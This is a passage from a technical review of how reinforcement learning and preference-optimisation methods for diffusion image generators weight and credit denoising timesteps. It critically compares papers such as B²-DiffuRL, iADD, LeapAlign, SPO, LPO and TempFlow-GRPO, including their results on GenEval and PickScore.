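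This argument holds only for pairs that the model already ranks correctly. The slope of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z), which is close to 0 when z is large and positive but close to −1 when z is large and negative, so a pair that the model ranks wrongly at high noise produces a large gradient. In practice, the loss outperformed uniform credit, with CLIP scores of 0.341 against 0.331 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.372 against 0.370 on the larger SDXL.

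Some of the conflict between "early" and "middle" may come from how papers count steps. The range that Shi and colleagues call the middle, steps 700 to 200 on Stable Diffusion's standard noise schedule, corresponds to about t = 0.77 to t = 0.36 in the flow-matching formula. Many flow-matching models take smaller steps at high noise. One common rule replaces evenly spaced values of t with 3t/(1 + 2t), so the first 30% of steps runs only from t = 1 to t = 0.875 and the final 40% covers everything below t = 0.67. That "late" window contains most of Shi and colleagues' middle range.

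### Starting late or starting early

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Better Alignment* for training the late steps first. Their method, B²-DiffuRL, starts with only the last few steps and expands backwards until it covers the entire trajectory. They reason that images at the early steps are noisy and the only reward comes at the end, so a model should first master the steps closest to the reward.

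On its own, this reasoning is doubtful for methods that learn only from scores. Lee and colleagues showed that estimates based on scores get noisier at late steps, because most of the variation in the final score comes from earlier in the trajectory. The second half of B²-DiffuRL addresses this problem. For each training window, Hu and colleagues generate an image up to the start of the window, finish it several times with different random noise, and train on the best and worst results. The images are identical up to that point, so any difference in their scores must come from the steps being trained.

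Training on pairs of images that branch from the same unfinished image also protects diversity. The two images usually share a style, so the training does little to favor one style over another. By contrast, a model tuned with DDPO learned to draw only cartoons for prompts such as "a bear washing dishes", where cartoons tend to score higher than photographs.

Hu and colleagues tested B²-DiffuRL on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 20 steps and the CLIP score as the reward, giving each method the same number of reward evaluations. They measured diversity with an Inception Score, which is higher when the images in a set are each distinct in content. For prompts about animals and activities, it was 1.318 for the base model, 1.289 after DDPO and 1.313 after B²-DiffuRL. On similar prompts held out of training, the CLIP scores were 0.352, 0.370 and 0.375, in the same order. Backward expansion without branching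 also beat DDPO on alignment, but Hu and colleagues compared it with training on all steps at once, not with an expansion that starts from the early steps.

Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) draw the opposite conclusion in *iADD*, arguing that early steps should be trained from the outset and that updating only late steps harms diversity. B²-DiffuRL leaves out the early steps only in its opening phase, although *iADD* describes it as never updating them. Their own method also expands to cover the whole trajectory, training 5 of the 20 steps at first, then 10, 15 and 20. The two methods therefore differ more in the order in which they add steps than in which steps they eventually train.

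Two of iADD's experiments isolate the effect of which denoising steps are trained. In the first, DDPO trained on any five steps produced more diverse images than DDPO trained on all twenty, at a similar reward. In the second, both runs used branching and trained on the same number of steps, and training on steps from anywhere in the trajectory produced more diverse images than training on late steps. These results are good reasons not to train on late steps alone, but they do not establish that early steps are best, because neither experiment includes a run trained only on early steps.

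The complete method also changes how the training images are made. It runs four versions of each image and, at a few points along the way, drops the versions that look unpromising and copies the promising ones. This makes it hard to say how much of the following results comes from the choice of steps:

- Across three types of prompt, the CLIP score rose from 0.327 for the base model to 0.342 with DDPO, 0.345 with B²-DiffuRL and 0.355 with iADD. The diversity score fell from 1.351 for the base model to 1.324 with iADD.
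- With a reward for correct perspective, iADD raised the reward from 0.611 to 0.776 and diversity from 1.274 to 1.288. Diversity fell to 1.260 with DDPO and 1.255 with B²-DiffuRL.
- In generated 3D bedrooms with a reward for placing the television opposite the bed, 59% of objects collided with another object under iADD, compared with 54% in the base model, 63% with DDPO and 64% with B²-DiffuRL.
- On the animal prompts, DanceGRPO had a slightly higher CLIP score than iADD, 0.389 against 0.383, but lower diversity, 1.275 against 1.304.

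Training times show the schedule's own effect more clearly. DDPO took 2.55 GPU hours to reach a CLIP score of 0.388, and 2.46 hours when it used iADD's growing set of steps. The same change cut B²-DiffuRL's time from 3.42 hours to 2.76. The full iADD method took 7.43 hours, mainly because it repeatedly scores unfinished images.

### What iADD's two propositions assume

Neupane and colleagues support their choice of steps with two propositions. The first concerns how far training can move the finished image. For a small change in the network's output, the total shift is

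shift in x_0 = Σ_t J_t · b_t · (change in output at step t)

where the sum runs over the trained steps, b_t is how far the sampler moves for a given output, and J_t is how strongly a small shift just after step t affects the finished image. The proposition states that steps spread over the whole trajectory produce a larger total shift than the same number of late steps. The proof says that b_t is larger at early steps, and that the late steps are contractive, meaning that they shrink small differences between images.

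Neither reason holds in general. In a flow-matching model with steps of equal length, b_t is the same at every step. Even if late steps shrink differences, that is not a reason to train the early steps, because an early change passes through every late step before it reaches the finished image and shrinks too.

What happens to an early change depends on the feature. Take a feature that varies across images like a Gaussian with standard deviation s. A deterministic sampler keeps each value the same number of standard deviations from the average, so a small shift at noise level t reaches the finished image multiplied by

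J = s / √((1 − t)² s² + t²)

A shift at t = 0.9, an early step, is multiplied by 4.1 for a feature with a large spread, such as layout with s = 4, and by 0.55 for texture with s = 0.5. At t = 0.1, a late step, the factor is about 1.1 for both. Early steps therefore have more control than late steps over layout but less over texture, so the proposition holds only for features with a large spread.

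Neupane and colleagues measured the total shift during training of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found that training spread-out steps moved the finished image more than training late steps. However, moving images further does not necessarily keep them diverse. In Beyler and Bach's handwritten-digit experiment, small early changes turned many ones into zeros, which made the set of images less varied.

The second proposition concerns the volume of possible outcomes, which a sampler shrinks when it turns a wide range of starting noise into a narrow range of pictures. For a deterministic sampler, the logarithm of the shrinkage is a sum with one term per step. Neupane and colleagues assume that each trained step shrinks the volume more than the same step in the base model, and that each untrained step behaves exactly as before. Under these assumptions, training fewer steps preserves more volume.

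Contrary to the proof's assumption, the untrained steps change too, because iADD uses LoRA, a small set of added weights that act at every step. The proof also gives each trained step the same amount of shrinkage regardless of how many steps are trained. If a model needs a certain total change to reach a given reward, training five steps instead of twenty could make each change four times as much, and the advantage would disappear. Finally, the proposition is about a deterministic sampler, but the image experiments used a random one.

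The measurement nevertheless agrees with the prediction. With equal computing time, the log-volume was −25,963 when only a few steps were trained and −27,568 when all were, a difference of 1,605 with a standard error of 437 over 24 pairs of images. Stable Diffusion 1.4 represents a picture as 16,384 numbers, so the difference is about 0.1 per number, or roughly 10% more spread in each. Training fewer steps seems to preserve volume in this model, though the proof does not explain why.

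### Sending reward gradients to the early steps

ReFL and DRaFT, which backpropagate through the reward model, trained late steps for practical reasons. DRaFT became unstable when it backpropagated through more than about five steps, because the gradients exploded, and backpropagating through many steps also takes too much memory. ReFL scores a prediction of the clean image, which is sharp enough only in the late steps. Training late steps shows only where these early methods could get a usable gradient, though it is sometimes mistaken for evidence that preferences belong to those steps.

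DRTune, a later method, can train the early steps because it treats the unfinished image entering the network as a constant. The derivative then flows back through the sampler's additions but not through the network itself, so it cannot explode. The derivative is less accurate, however, because DRTune sets J to 1 in the formula above at every step, although the true factor at t = 0.9 was 4.1 for layout and 0.55 for texture.

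Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LeapAlign*, keep part of this missing information. They generate an image with the usual 25 steps, pick two random noise levels k and j with k > j, and replace the trajectory with two long leaps, one from k to j and one from j to the finished image. The gradient through these leaps is

−j · ∂v(x_j)/∂θ − (k − j) · ∂v(x_k)/∂θ + j(k − j) · ∂v(x_j)/∂x_j · ∂v(x_k)/∂θ

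where v is the velocity and θ stands for the network's weights. The first two terms are the direct effects of changing the velocity at j and at k. The third describes how the network at j reacts to the change at k. DRTune drops this third term, while LeapAlign multiplies it by 0.3, which worked better than either dropping it or keeping it whole.

LeapAlign can update any step, but it does not train them all equally. If k and j are drawn uniformly, the average weight of the direct terms at noise level t is t(2 − t), which is 0.99 at t = 0.9 and 0.19 at t = 0.1. A separate rule gives less weight to leaps that land far from the real trajectory, which probably reduces the emphasis on early steps somewhat.

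Liang and colleagues compared these methods on FLUX.1-dev. They used HPS-v2.1 as the reward and took training prompts from GenEval's scripts. The table shows GenEval accuracy for these methods and for MixGRPO, a relative of Flow-GRPO.

| Method | Overall | Two objects | Counting | Attribute binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 65.4% | 86.6% | 66.9% | 45.3% |
| ReFL | 70.1% | 92.7% | 69.1% | 57.0% |
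| DRTune | 71.0% | 93.7% | 73.1% | 55.5% |
| MixGRPO | 72.3% | 93.7% | 80.0% | 56.3% |
| LeapAlign | 74.2% | 96.5% | 72.5% | 66.0% |

LeapAlign has the best overall result, but access to early steps explains only part of it. DRTune can also train early steps, yet it scores less than one point higher than ReFL, which cannot. LeapAlign also differs from both in other ways, notably by scoring the finished image instead of a prediction of it. It is far ahead on attribute binding (giving each object the right colour) but behind both DRTune and MixGRPO on counting, even though the number of objects is part of an image's coarse structure.

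In a cleaner comparison that kept the method fixed, Liang and colleagues also trained LeapAlign on only the late half of the process, with both leaps starting at or below t = 0.5. The GenEval score was lower than with the full range, so adding the early half to the late half improves the score. They did not test the early half alone.

The training prompts also matter. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, also tuned FLUX.1-dev with ReFL and HPS-v2.1, but on general prompts. ReFL lowered the GenEval score from 0.678 to 0.656, whereas it had raised the score when trained on GenEval-style prompts. DanceGRPO, which trains both early and late steps, lowered it more, to 0.585. Training the early steps evidently improves composition only if the reward and the prompts target it.

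### Reward hacking at the late steps

Image quality can fall while the reward rises if training exploits the reward model's errors, which is called reward hacking. Shen and colleagues list several known biases: HPS-v2 gives higher scores to reddish images, PickScore to purple ones and ImageReward to overexposed ones. Reward models also tend to give higher scores to smooth images with little detail. Shen and colleagues suspected that training on late steps makes reward hacking worse.

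Testing this required an accurate clean image at every noise level. The paper's method, Direct-Align, starts from a finished picture, adds noise and records it. The network removes a small part of that noise, and the program uses the record to subtract the rest exactly. The result is sharp enough to score even when the network's input was almost pure noise, and the derivative passes through only one call to the network.

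One experiment trained FLUX.1-dev with PickScore on the first 25% of noise levels, the last 25%, or all of them. Annotators saw three images for each of 200 prompts and marked the one that was most oversaturated, oversmoothed or lacking in detail. They marked images from the model trained on the last 25% much more often, but still marked the fully trained model's images at a considerable rate.

This fits the order in which images form. Smoothness and fine grain are still undecided at late steps, so a network can most easily learn there to produce the smooth surfaces that the reward model scores too highly. At high noise these details are hidden, and the network can learn only the part of the reward that depends on coarse structure. But the annotators had to pick the worst of three images, and the experiment did not compare models with equal reward gains, so a model that changed very little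 would also have looked clean.

Training early steps was also not enough to prevent reward hacking in the main experiment. Shen and colleagues had annotators rate the realism of images from each model. They rated 8.2% of images excellent for the base model, 5.5% for ReFL and 5.9% for Direct-Align, even though Direct-Align trains early steps and gives late ones less weight. The share rose to 38.9% only when the researchers also changed the reward, scoring each image by how much better it matched a prompt with desirable words, such as "realistic", than one with undesirable words. Choosing the right steps limits the harm from a biased reward, but correcting the reward had a much larger effect.

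### One network for every step

All of these experiments control where the loss is computed, but because every step uses the same weights, they do not control where the model changes. If training at noise level t changes the weights by a small amount Δθ, the velocity at another level s changes by approximately

∂v(x_s)/∂θ · Δθ

which is zero only if the two levels happen to depend on the weights in unrelated ways. The network receives t as an input, so it can learn to behave differently at different levels, but a loss on a few steps does nothing to keep the others as they were.

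The results for ReFL suggest that training the late steps also altered the early ones. ReFL trains only late steps, by which time the layout is mostly settled. Yet in the experiment by Liang and colleagues, it raised accuracy on spatial position, such as placing one object to the left of another, from 19.5% to 26.8%. Their example images still had layouts similar to the base model's, so the change may have been modest, but late adjustments to texture could hardly have moved objects at all.

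Other results suggest that training at one noise level does not carry over fully to all the others. For Shi and colleagues, some tenths of the noise levels worked less well than the whole range, and for Kim and colleagues, the late window worked less well than the early one. Training probably carries over best between neighbouring noise levels, because they require similar outputs. That would also explain why DanceGRPO can skip a random 40% of its steps with little effect on results, while leaving out one continuous stretch can make them noticeably worse.

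Even with separate networks, the late steps would depend on the early ones, because training the early steps changes the unfinished images that the late steps receive. A correction the late steps learned on the old images may not suit the new ones. This problem arises in B²-DiffuRL each time its training window expands backwards, because the newly trained steps alter the images that the previously trained steps start from.

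A good result from early-only training therefore means that early noise levels supply a useful training signal for the network as a whole. It doesn't show whether the improvement comes from what the tuned network does at those levels or at later ones. One can test this by using the tuned weights for some steps and the base weights for the rest, as P-GRAFT does, so that a change learned at one noise level cannot act at another.

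## Experiments that give each denoising step its own preference label or credit

In most of the experiments above, every trained step received the label or score of the finished image. Other methods give each step its own label or score. They differ in how they evaluate an unfinished image, and conclusions about early and late steps depend heavily on that choice.

### A picture can win on layout and lose on detail

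*Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (Liang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with two images for the prompt "A cat jumps on a dog". People prefer the image with the better arrangement of the animals, even though the cat's leg merges with the dog's body and the other image has cleaner details. Diffusion-DPO applies this preference to every denoising step, so it trains the model towards the merged leg at the late steps, when such details form.

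*Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) gives some idea of how common such conflicts are in the first version of Pick-a-Pic, which contains 511,840 pairs with a winner. An automatic aesthetic predictor scores the winner below the loser in nearly half of them, and the winner's CLIP score is lower in about 40%. Over 70% of winners are lower on at least one of the two, which is close to what two unrelated scores would give (1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 70%). The aesthetic score predicts people's choices little better than a coin toss, either because the annotators cared more about other things or because the predictor is poor.

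In *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raise an objection that applies even if people care about only one thing. The right score for an unfinished image is V, the average reward of all the pictures it could become. The finished picture is a single draw from these, so the better of two unfinished images can still become the worse picture. Ren and colleagues show pairs of trajectories whose order changes during denoising, by both aesthetic score and ImageReward, but they don't report how often this happens. They scored predictions of the clean image, so some of the changes may come from scoring blurry images.

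They also argue that copied labels send the gradient in the wrong direction. Their example is D3PO, which generates two images from different starting noise, ranks them with a reward model and applies the ranking to every step. Suppose the network responds to a change in its weights in the same way at both unfinished images. The update at one step then moves the network's output in the direction

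(winner's next state − loser's next state) + (loser's mean next state − winner's mean next state)

where the mean next state is the sampler's result before it adds fresh noise. Ren and colleagues point out that the second bracket points towards the loser. But each next state is its mean plus fresh noise, so the whole sum is simply the winner's fresh noise minus the loser's. The second bracket removes the difference that the two images inherited from earlier steps, for which this step deserves no credit. The direction is therefore right on average but very noisy, since the fresh noise at one step is only a small part of what made one picture better than the other.

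TailorPO draws two candidates for the next state from the same unfinished image and ranks them by the scores of their clean-image predictions. It trains on this pair, then continues from the higher-ranked candidate. With the aesthetic predictor as the reward, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 5.79 before training. Ranking each step separately raised the score to 6.40, and also drawing both candidates from the same unfinished image raised it to 6.69. D3PO, which uses copied labels, reached 6.46 in runs with other random seeds. Separate labels for each step therefore improved on D3PO only when both candidates came from the same unfinished image.

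The accuracy of TailorPO's labels depends on the accuracy of its predicted scores. To check these scores, Ren and colleagues took 100 unfinished images at each of several steps and finished each one 100 times. For the untuned model, the predicted aesthetic score differed from the average score of the finished images by 5.5% at step 12 of 20 and by 0.5% at step 1 (steps count down to the clean image). An error of 5.5% is about 0.3 points, but any error that both candidates share does not affect their ranking. Training also used the noisier steps 16 and 20, which the check did not cover.

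### Comparing candidates from one unfinished image

Step-by-step preference optimization (SPO), the method of Liang, Yuan and colleagues, also compares candidates with a shared past. At each step it draws four candidates for the next state from the current unfinished image. A scorer picks the best and the worst, which become the winner and loser in a DPO loss applied to that single step. SPO then picks one of the four at random and continues from there. Without this random choice, tuning lowered the model's PickScore from 20.53 to 17.87 when SPO always continued from the best candidate, and to 19.36 when it always continued from the worst. Liang, Yuan and colleagues think this is because the model then trains on too narrow a set of unfinished images. But TailorPO continues from the winner without the same collapse, so the harm must also depend on other details of the method.

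Candidates that are only one step apart have nearly the same layout, so the comparison mostly concerns details. For SDXL, the differences after one step were too small to judge, so SPO compares candidates after four steps. Consistent with this focus on detail, SPO improved aesthetics more than Diffusion-DPO did, but improved composition less. On SDXL, SPO raised the aesthetic score from 5.95 to 6.36, while Diffusion-DPO reached 6.02. On GenEval's tests of composition, SPO raised accuracy from 53.4% to 55.2%, while Diffusion-DPO reached 59.6%. SPO also needed about a fifth of Diffusion-DPO's computing time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and about a twentieth on SDXL.

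SPO's scorer is a version of PickScore that also takes the noise level as input. To train it, Liang, Yuan and colleagues add the same amount of noise to both images of a human-labelled pair and keep the label. Keeping the label does less harm here than the similar assumption SPO was meant to avoid, because the scorer learns how often people chose the image behind each noisy one. Where noise hides the relevant difference, its best prediction is close to 50%.

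In practice, this scorer is unreliable on very noisy images. SPO therefore trains only on steps 0 to 750, on a scale where 1,000 is pure noise. On Stable Diffusion's noise schedule, step 750 corresponds to about t = 0.80 in the flow-matching formula. When Liang, Yuan and colleagues extended training to step 1,000, PickScore fell from 21.43 to 19.77, below the untuned model's score.

### A scorer that can read noisy images

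*Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model* introduced latent preference optimization (LPO), which keeps SPO's procedure but replaces the scorer. The new scorer is built from a diffusion model, which has already learned to process images at every noise level. It compares the network's internal features with an encoding of the prompt, so it doesn't need a prediction of the clean image.

This scorer also learns from Pick-a-Pic pairs with added noise, but only after a filter removes many of them. The filter keeps a pair only if the winner matches the prompt at least as well as the loser on two automatic measures and has an aesthetic score no more than 0.5 points below the loser's. This leaves 168,539 pairs.

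The table compares both papers' results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 when training covers only some of the steps. LPO's ranges end 50 steps below the upper limits shown.

| Steps trained | SPO: PickScore | LPO: PickScore | LPO: aesthetic score | LPO: GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 20.53 | 20.56 | 5.47 | 42.6% |
| 0–250 (latest) | 20.61 | 20.46 | 5.43 | 40.1% |
| 250–500 | 20.60 | 20.76 | 5.53 | 43.0% |
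| 500–750 | 20.43 | 20.95 | 5.74 | 44.4% |
| 750–1,000 (earliest) | not tested | 21.54 | 5.85 | 48.3% |
| 0–750 | 21.43 | 21.02 | 5.77 | 44.9% |
| 0–1,000 | 19.77 | 21.69 | 5.95 | 48.4% |

With SPO's scorer, adding the earliest quarter of the steps to training ruined the model. With LPO's scorer, training on that quarter alone produced 87% of the full gain in PickScore and almost all of the gain on GenEval. Both experiments used the same base model, the same 4,000 prompts, 20 sampling steps and four candidates per step. They differed in KL penalty strength and in how they discarded unclear pairs, but the scorer is the most likely cause of the opposite results. SPO's result at high noise therefore reflects the limits of its scorer and is not evidence that early steps are unimportant.

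The scorer also affects what the model learns from a given set of steps. The LPO paper tested SPO's released model, which was trained on steps 0 to 750, and reported 40.5% on GenEval and an aesthetic score of 5.93. Training with LPO on nearly the same range gave 44.9% and 5.77, so LPO's scorer improved composition more and aesthetics less.

The same caution applies to LPO's poor results at late steps. The sampler adds little noise there, so the four candidates are almost identical and even a good scorer has little to compare. LPO partly compensates by accepting smaller score differences at these steps. The poor results could still mean either that there is little to learn at late steps or that LPO's pairs capture little of what could be learned.

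LPO's filter could also favour early steps, because it selects for pictures that match the prompt. A stricter filter, which never allowed the winner a lower aesthetic score, produced a model with an aesthetic score of 6.39 and a GenEval accuracy of 45.8%, while a looser filter gave 5.75 and 48.6%. The experiment on step ranges used only a filter of intermediate strictness. Its scorer correlated more with differences in CLIP score (0.36) than in aesthetic score (0.11), and a scorer that mostly measures content should favour the steps where content settles. However, the aesthetic score also rose most when training covered the earliest quarter of steps, so the scorer's emphasis on content is probably not the whole explanation.

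### Branching at a single step

Reinforcement learning can avoid scoring unfinished images by finishing them first. *TempFlow-GRPO* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2025) runs the deterministic sampler up to a chosen step, takes one random step, and then finishes the image deterministically. This limits B²-DiffuRL's branching to one random step, so differences between the branches' final scores come from that step alone.

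He and colleagues used this to measure how much each step can change the score. For 200 prompts with 24 images each, the spread in PickScore was largest when the random step was one of the first three and close to zero when it came near the end. However, the sampler also adds much more noise early on. The fresh noise has a standard deviation of

σ_t · √Δt, where σ_t = a · √(t/(1 − t))

Here Δt is the length of the step and a is a constant. For steps of equal length, this noise is nine times as large at t = 0.9 as at t = 0.1. When the noise is small, the spread in the score is roughly the noise times the slope of the reward. The early peak therefore shows where this sampler explores most, which may not be where the reward is most sensitive to a change.

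TempFlow-GRPO also weights the loss at each step in proportion to this noise. He and colleagues justify the weights by writing out the gradient at one step, which is proportional to

√(Δt · (1 − t)/t) · fresh noise · advantage · ∂v/∂θ

The factor √((1 − t)/t) rises from 1/3 at t = 0.9 to 3 at t = 0.1, and they take this to mean that late steps dominate training. Multiplying by the noise-aware weight leaves only Δt, so steps of equal length count equally.

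This reasoning holds for the branching method, which standardises the branches' scores at each step. Steps where the branches hardly differ therefore produce as strong an average signal as steps where they differ a lot, and the remaining factor favours late steps.

In Flow-GRPO, all steps share one advantage. The fresh noise at each step correlates with that advantage in proportion to the noise's effect on the score. This correlation contains the factor √(t/(1 − t)), which cancels the late-step factor. To a first approximation, Flow-GRPO's average gradient therefore gives steps of equal length equal weight, apart from the slope of the reward. The random error in the gradient does not cancel and is about nine times as large at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9. Adding noise-aware weights to Flow-GRPO reduces this late error but also tilts the average gradient towards early steps.

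In the ablations, these weights mattered more than the credit for individual steps. After 1,200 updates, Flow-GRPO scored 0.82 on GenEval without the weights and 0.92 with them. Branching added about 5 percentage points, and comparing only images with the same starting noise added another 2. The complete method reached 0.95 in about 2,000 updates, compared with about 5,600 for Flow-GRPO. Each update required several times as much sampling, but He and colleagues still needed less computing time overall.

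### Crediting each step with its gain

Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, the method of Savani and colleagues, gives each step credit for the change in predicted reward:

gain = predicted reward after the step − predicted reward before it

The method predicts the reward at each step by finishing the partly denoised image deterministically in five steps and scoring the result. The step-by-step gains in predicted reward along a trajectory add up to the final reward minus the reward predicted from the starting noise.

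Suppose two trajectories have four steps each and start from the same noise, with these predicted rewards:

| | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory A | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Trajectory B | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

A and B both finish at 0.90, so comparing their final scores gives no training signal. The gains at each step are +0.30, −0.20, +0.25 and +0.05 for A, and +0.05, +0.20, +0.10 and +0.05 for B. Savani and colleagues subtract the mean of all eight gains, 0.10, and divide by their standard deviation, about 0.146. The resulting advantages are +1.37, −2.06, +1.03 and −0.34 for A, and −0.34, +0.69, 0 and −0.34 for B, so training discourages A's second step even though the final picture is good.

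The last step gets a negative advantage in both trajectories even though it improved the picture. This does no harm on average, because subtracting the same constant from every gain doesn't change the average gradient. Savani and colleagues also tried subtracting a running average for each step separately and saw no significant improvement.

If the predicted reward were exactly V, A's second step should get no credit for the recovery that followed it, because later changes in V average zero and would only add noise to its credit. If the prediction is imperfect, the later gains could contain useful information. Savani and colleagues tested this by giving each step a share of the later gains and found that it did no better.

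They also tried standardising the gains separately at each step, which makes the small late gains count as much as the large early ones. This slowed training, but the final reward was similar. Runs that used two, five and eight quick steps for the prediction gave similar curves.

The complete Stepwise-Flow-GRPO method usually learned faster than Flow-GRPO, but the final models were often close. After training with PickScore, both scored 0.60 on GenEval without classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the prompt's influence. With guidance, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO scored 0.71 and Flow-GRPO 0.68. The difference was clearer with a reward for rendering text, where Flow-GRPO's training broke down after about 500 updates while Stepwise-Flow-GRPO kept improving. Part of the advantage may come from using the same starting noise within each group, which removes one source of variation regardless of how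 the steps get their credit.

### Adding credit for later effects

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects*, use a similar gain in their method, TurningPoint-GRPO. They finish the image with all the remaining deterministic steps, once from the state before a random step and once from the state after it. The gain is the difference between the two scores:

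r_t = R(finished from x_{t−1}) − R(finished from x_t)

This avoids the error from finishing in a few quick steps, but it takes more computing time.

The method also gives some steps credit for what happens later. A turning point is a step where the change in reward switches direction to match the overall trend. Its credit is the final reward minus the reward predicted before the step. In the example above, A's third step is a turning point, so its credit rises from 0.25 to 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. The first step has a separate rule: it receives credit for the whole later change if its own gain has the same sign. B's first step raised the predicted reward by only 0.05, but its credit is 0.40.

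This rule could exaggerate the importance of small early gains. B's first step gets credit for improvements that may have come from luck at later steps. If the trajectory had ended badly, the rule would have left that step's credit at 0.05. The later changes therefore don't average out to zero as they would if the rule always included them.

Tong and colleagues compared the methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the same settings. They tested TempFlow-GRPO with its branching but without its weights, and two versions of their own method that define turning points slightly differently.

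| Method | GenEval | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 0.967 | 24.02 |
| TempFlow-GRPO, branching only | 0.970 | 24.45 |
| TurningPoint-GRPO, basic definition | 0.971 | 24.73 |
| TurningPoint-GRPO, stricter definition | 0.973 | 24.67 |

The GenEval scores are so close to the maximum that they barely distinguish the methods. The differences in PickScore are larger, and branching alone accounts for more than half of the improvement. No version used the gains without the turning-point rule, so the experiment does not show whether the rule helps.

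More precise credit did not always produce better pictures. With a reward for rendering text correctly, the branching-only method raised text accuracy from 95.8% to 96.9%, but an automatic image-quality score fell from 3.46 to 2.76. The stricter version of TurningPoint-GRPO reached 96.5% accuracy with a quality score of 3.48.

Tong and colleagues also varied how many of the ten steps were random and therefore available for training. Leaving out the last two improved the results, while training on only four steps made them much worse. They suggest that the four-step range misses later turning points. A simpler possibility is that training on the middle steps helps whether or not they contain turning points.

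### Better credit or less noisy gradients?

Flow-GRPO gives every denoising step the same credit, which makes the basic policy gradient noisier but does not bias it. Comparing branches from one unfinished image, or crediting a step with its own gain, removes much of that noise, so these methods can help without correcting a mistake in Flow-GRPO's credit.

If noise were the main problem, better credit would mostly make training faster, and many of the results fit this. TempFlow-GRPO and Flow-GRPO both reached 0.95 on GenEval, but TempFlow-GRPO needed roughly a third as many updates. Savani and colleagues' two ways of standardising gains ended at similar rewards. TailorPO improved on copied labels only when it compared candidates that shared the same earlier steps, which is a way to reduce noise.

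Other results are harder to attribute to speed alone. Flow-GRPO broke down on text rendering, and Tong and colleagues' models finished with different PickScores. Noisy gradients could cause both by making training unstable or leaving it unfinished. But noise-aware weights and the turning-point rule also change the average gradient, so these methods may be optimising a slightly different objective.

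One could separate the two explanations by generating very many images per prompt and averaging Flow-GRPO's gradient until its noise is negligible. If a per-step method has the same average gradient, its advantage comes from lower noise. If the gradients differ, one could train briefly with each and see which raises the reward more.

The sampler is also worth varying because it determines where the model explores. Savani and colleagues tried one that adds no fresh noise at the first step and the most around t = 0.7. The model still learned faster with stepwise credit than with uniform credit, so the advantage of stepwise credit doesn't require a sampler that adds most of its noise at the start. Repeating He and colleagues' branching measurement with this sampler would show how much of the early peak in reward spread comes from the noise schedule and how much from the reward itself.

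## Experiments that reweight the timesteps, and why the best weighting depends on the reward

Training only some of the steps gives each noise level a weight of one or zero. Most methods train on all noise levels but weight some more heavily than others. This happens even when nobody chooses a weighting, because the type of error a loss measures implies one.

### The weights hidden in a prediction target

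A velocity implies both a clean-image prediction, x_t − t · v, and a noise prediction, x_t + (1 − t) · v. If the velocity is wrong by e, the clean image is wrong by t · e and the noise by (1 − t) · e. Squaring these errors gives the weight that each loss puts on the squared velocity error:

| Error that the loss measures | Weight | At t = 0.8 (early) | At t = 0.5 | At t = 0.2 (late) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
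| Clean image | t² | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Velocity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise | (1 − t)² | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.64 |

A loss on the clean image weights a velocity error at t = 0.8 sixteen times as heavily as the same error at t = 0.2, and a loss on the noise reverses that ratio.

*Timestep Weighting* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that three related reinforcement learning methods measure different errors. Flow Policy Optimization (FPO) measures the noise error, its successor FPO++ the velocity error, and V-GRPO the clean-image error. (Ma and colleagues count t upwards from noise, so t and 1 − t change places in their formulas.) The choice of error can determine whether training works. The FPO paper reported unstable training and worsening pictures when FPO was used to tune an image generator. Ma and colleagues saw much less of this problem, for several rewards, when they replaced velocity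 weights with clean-image weights.

The choice of a neutral weighting is a convention. Weighting velocity errors by t² favours early steps, but it is equivalent to weighting clean-image errors evenly across all steps. A claim that a loss "favours early steps" therefore needs a stated baseline, and this section uses the velocity error. Comparing two rewards under the same baseline avoids this problem.

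The weights in a plain regression loss matter because training is short and all the noise levels share one network. With unlimited training and a large enough network, the error would reach its minimum at every noise level, whatever the weights. The best weighting therefore shows at which noise levels limited training helps most.

### Weights in preference-pair training

In Diffusion-DPO, a larger weight ω_t makes the first updates at timestep t bigger. But because ω_t sits inside the logistic function, the loss then flattens out after a smaller change to the network. A larger ω_t therefore also acts as a stronger penalty for moving away from the base model.

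Most work on Diffusion-DPO keeps ω_t constant. Because the loss is computed from noise errors, a constant ω_t leaves the bias towards late steps shown in the last row of the table. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (Kang, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in a tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. It compared the noise errors of the tuned model with those of the reference model used in the loss, for 500 image pairs in each of ten ranges of noise. The difference between the two errors, which serves as a reward in the loss, was smaller at early steps, so the model had a weaker signal to learn from there.

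One remedy they tried was to sample early noise levels more often. The other was to multiply the implied reward by one plus a rescaled version of 1/√SNR. The term 1/√SNR grows with noise and equals t/(1 − t) in the flow-matching formula.

It is not entirely clear whether the first remedy favours the early or the late steps. Kang and colleagues describe the early steps as the ones that form semantic structure, and their second remedy clearly raises the weight at high noise. But their sampling formula gives noise level t a probability proportional to 0.9^t, and they number the levels from the clean image upwards, so the formula as written would favour the late steps. The exponent most likely counts steps from the start of generation instead.

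The table shows how often the tuned model's picture scored higher than the base model's, averaged over five automatic scores. "Reference updates" means periodically replacing the frozen base model in the loss with a recent copy of the tuned model, provided the copy has not changed too much.

| Change to Diffusion-DPO | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 69.4% |
| New sampling only | 67.8% |
| Reference updates only | 76.8% |
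| Reference updates and new sampling | 77.0% |
| Reference updates, new sampling and new weights | 78.8% |

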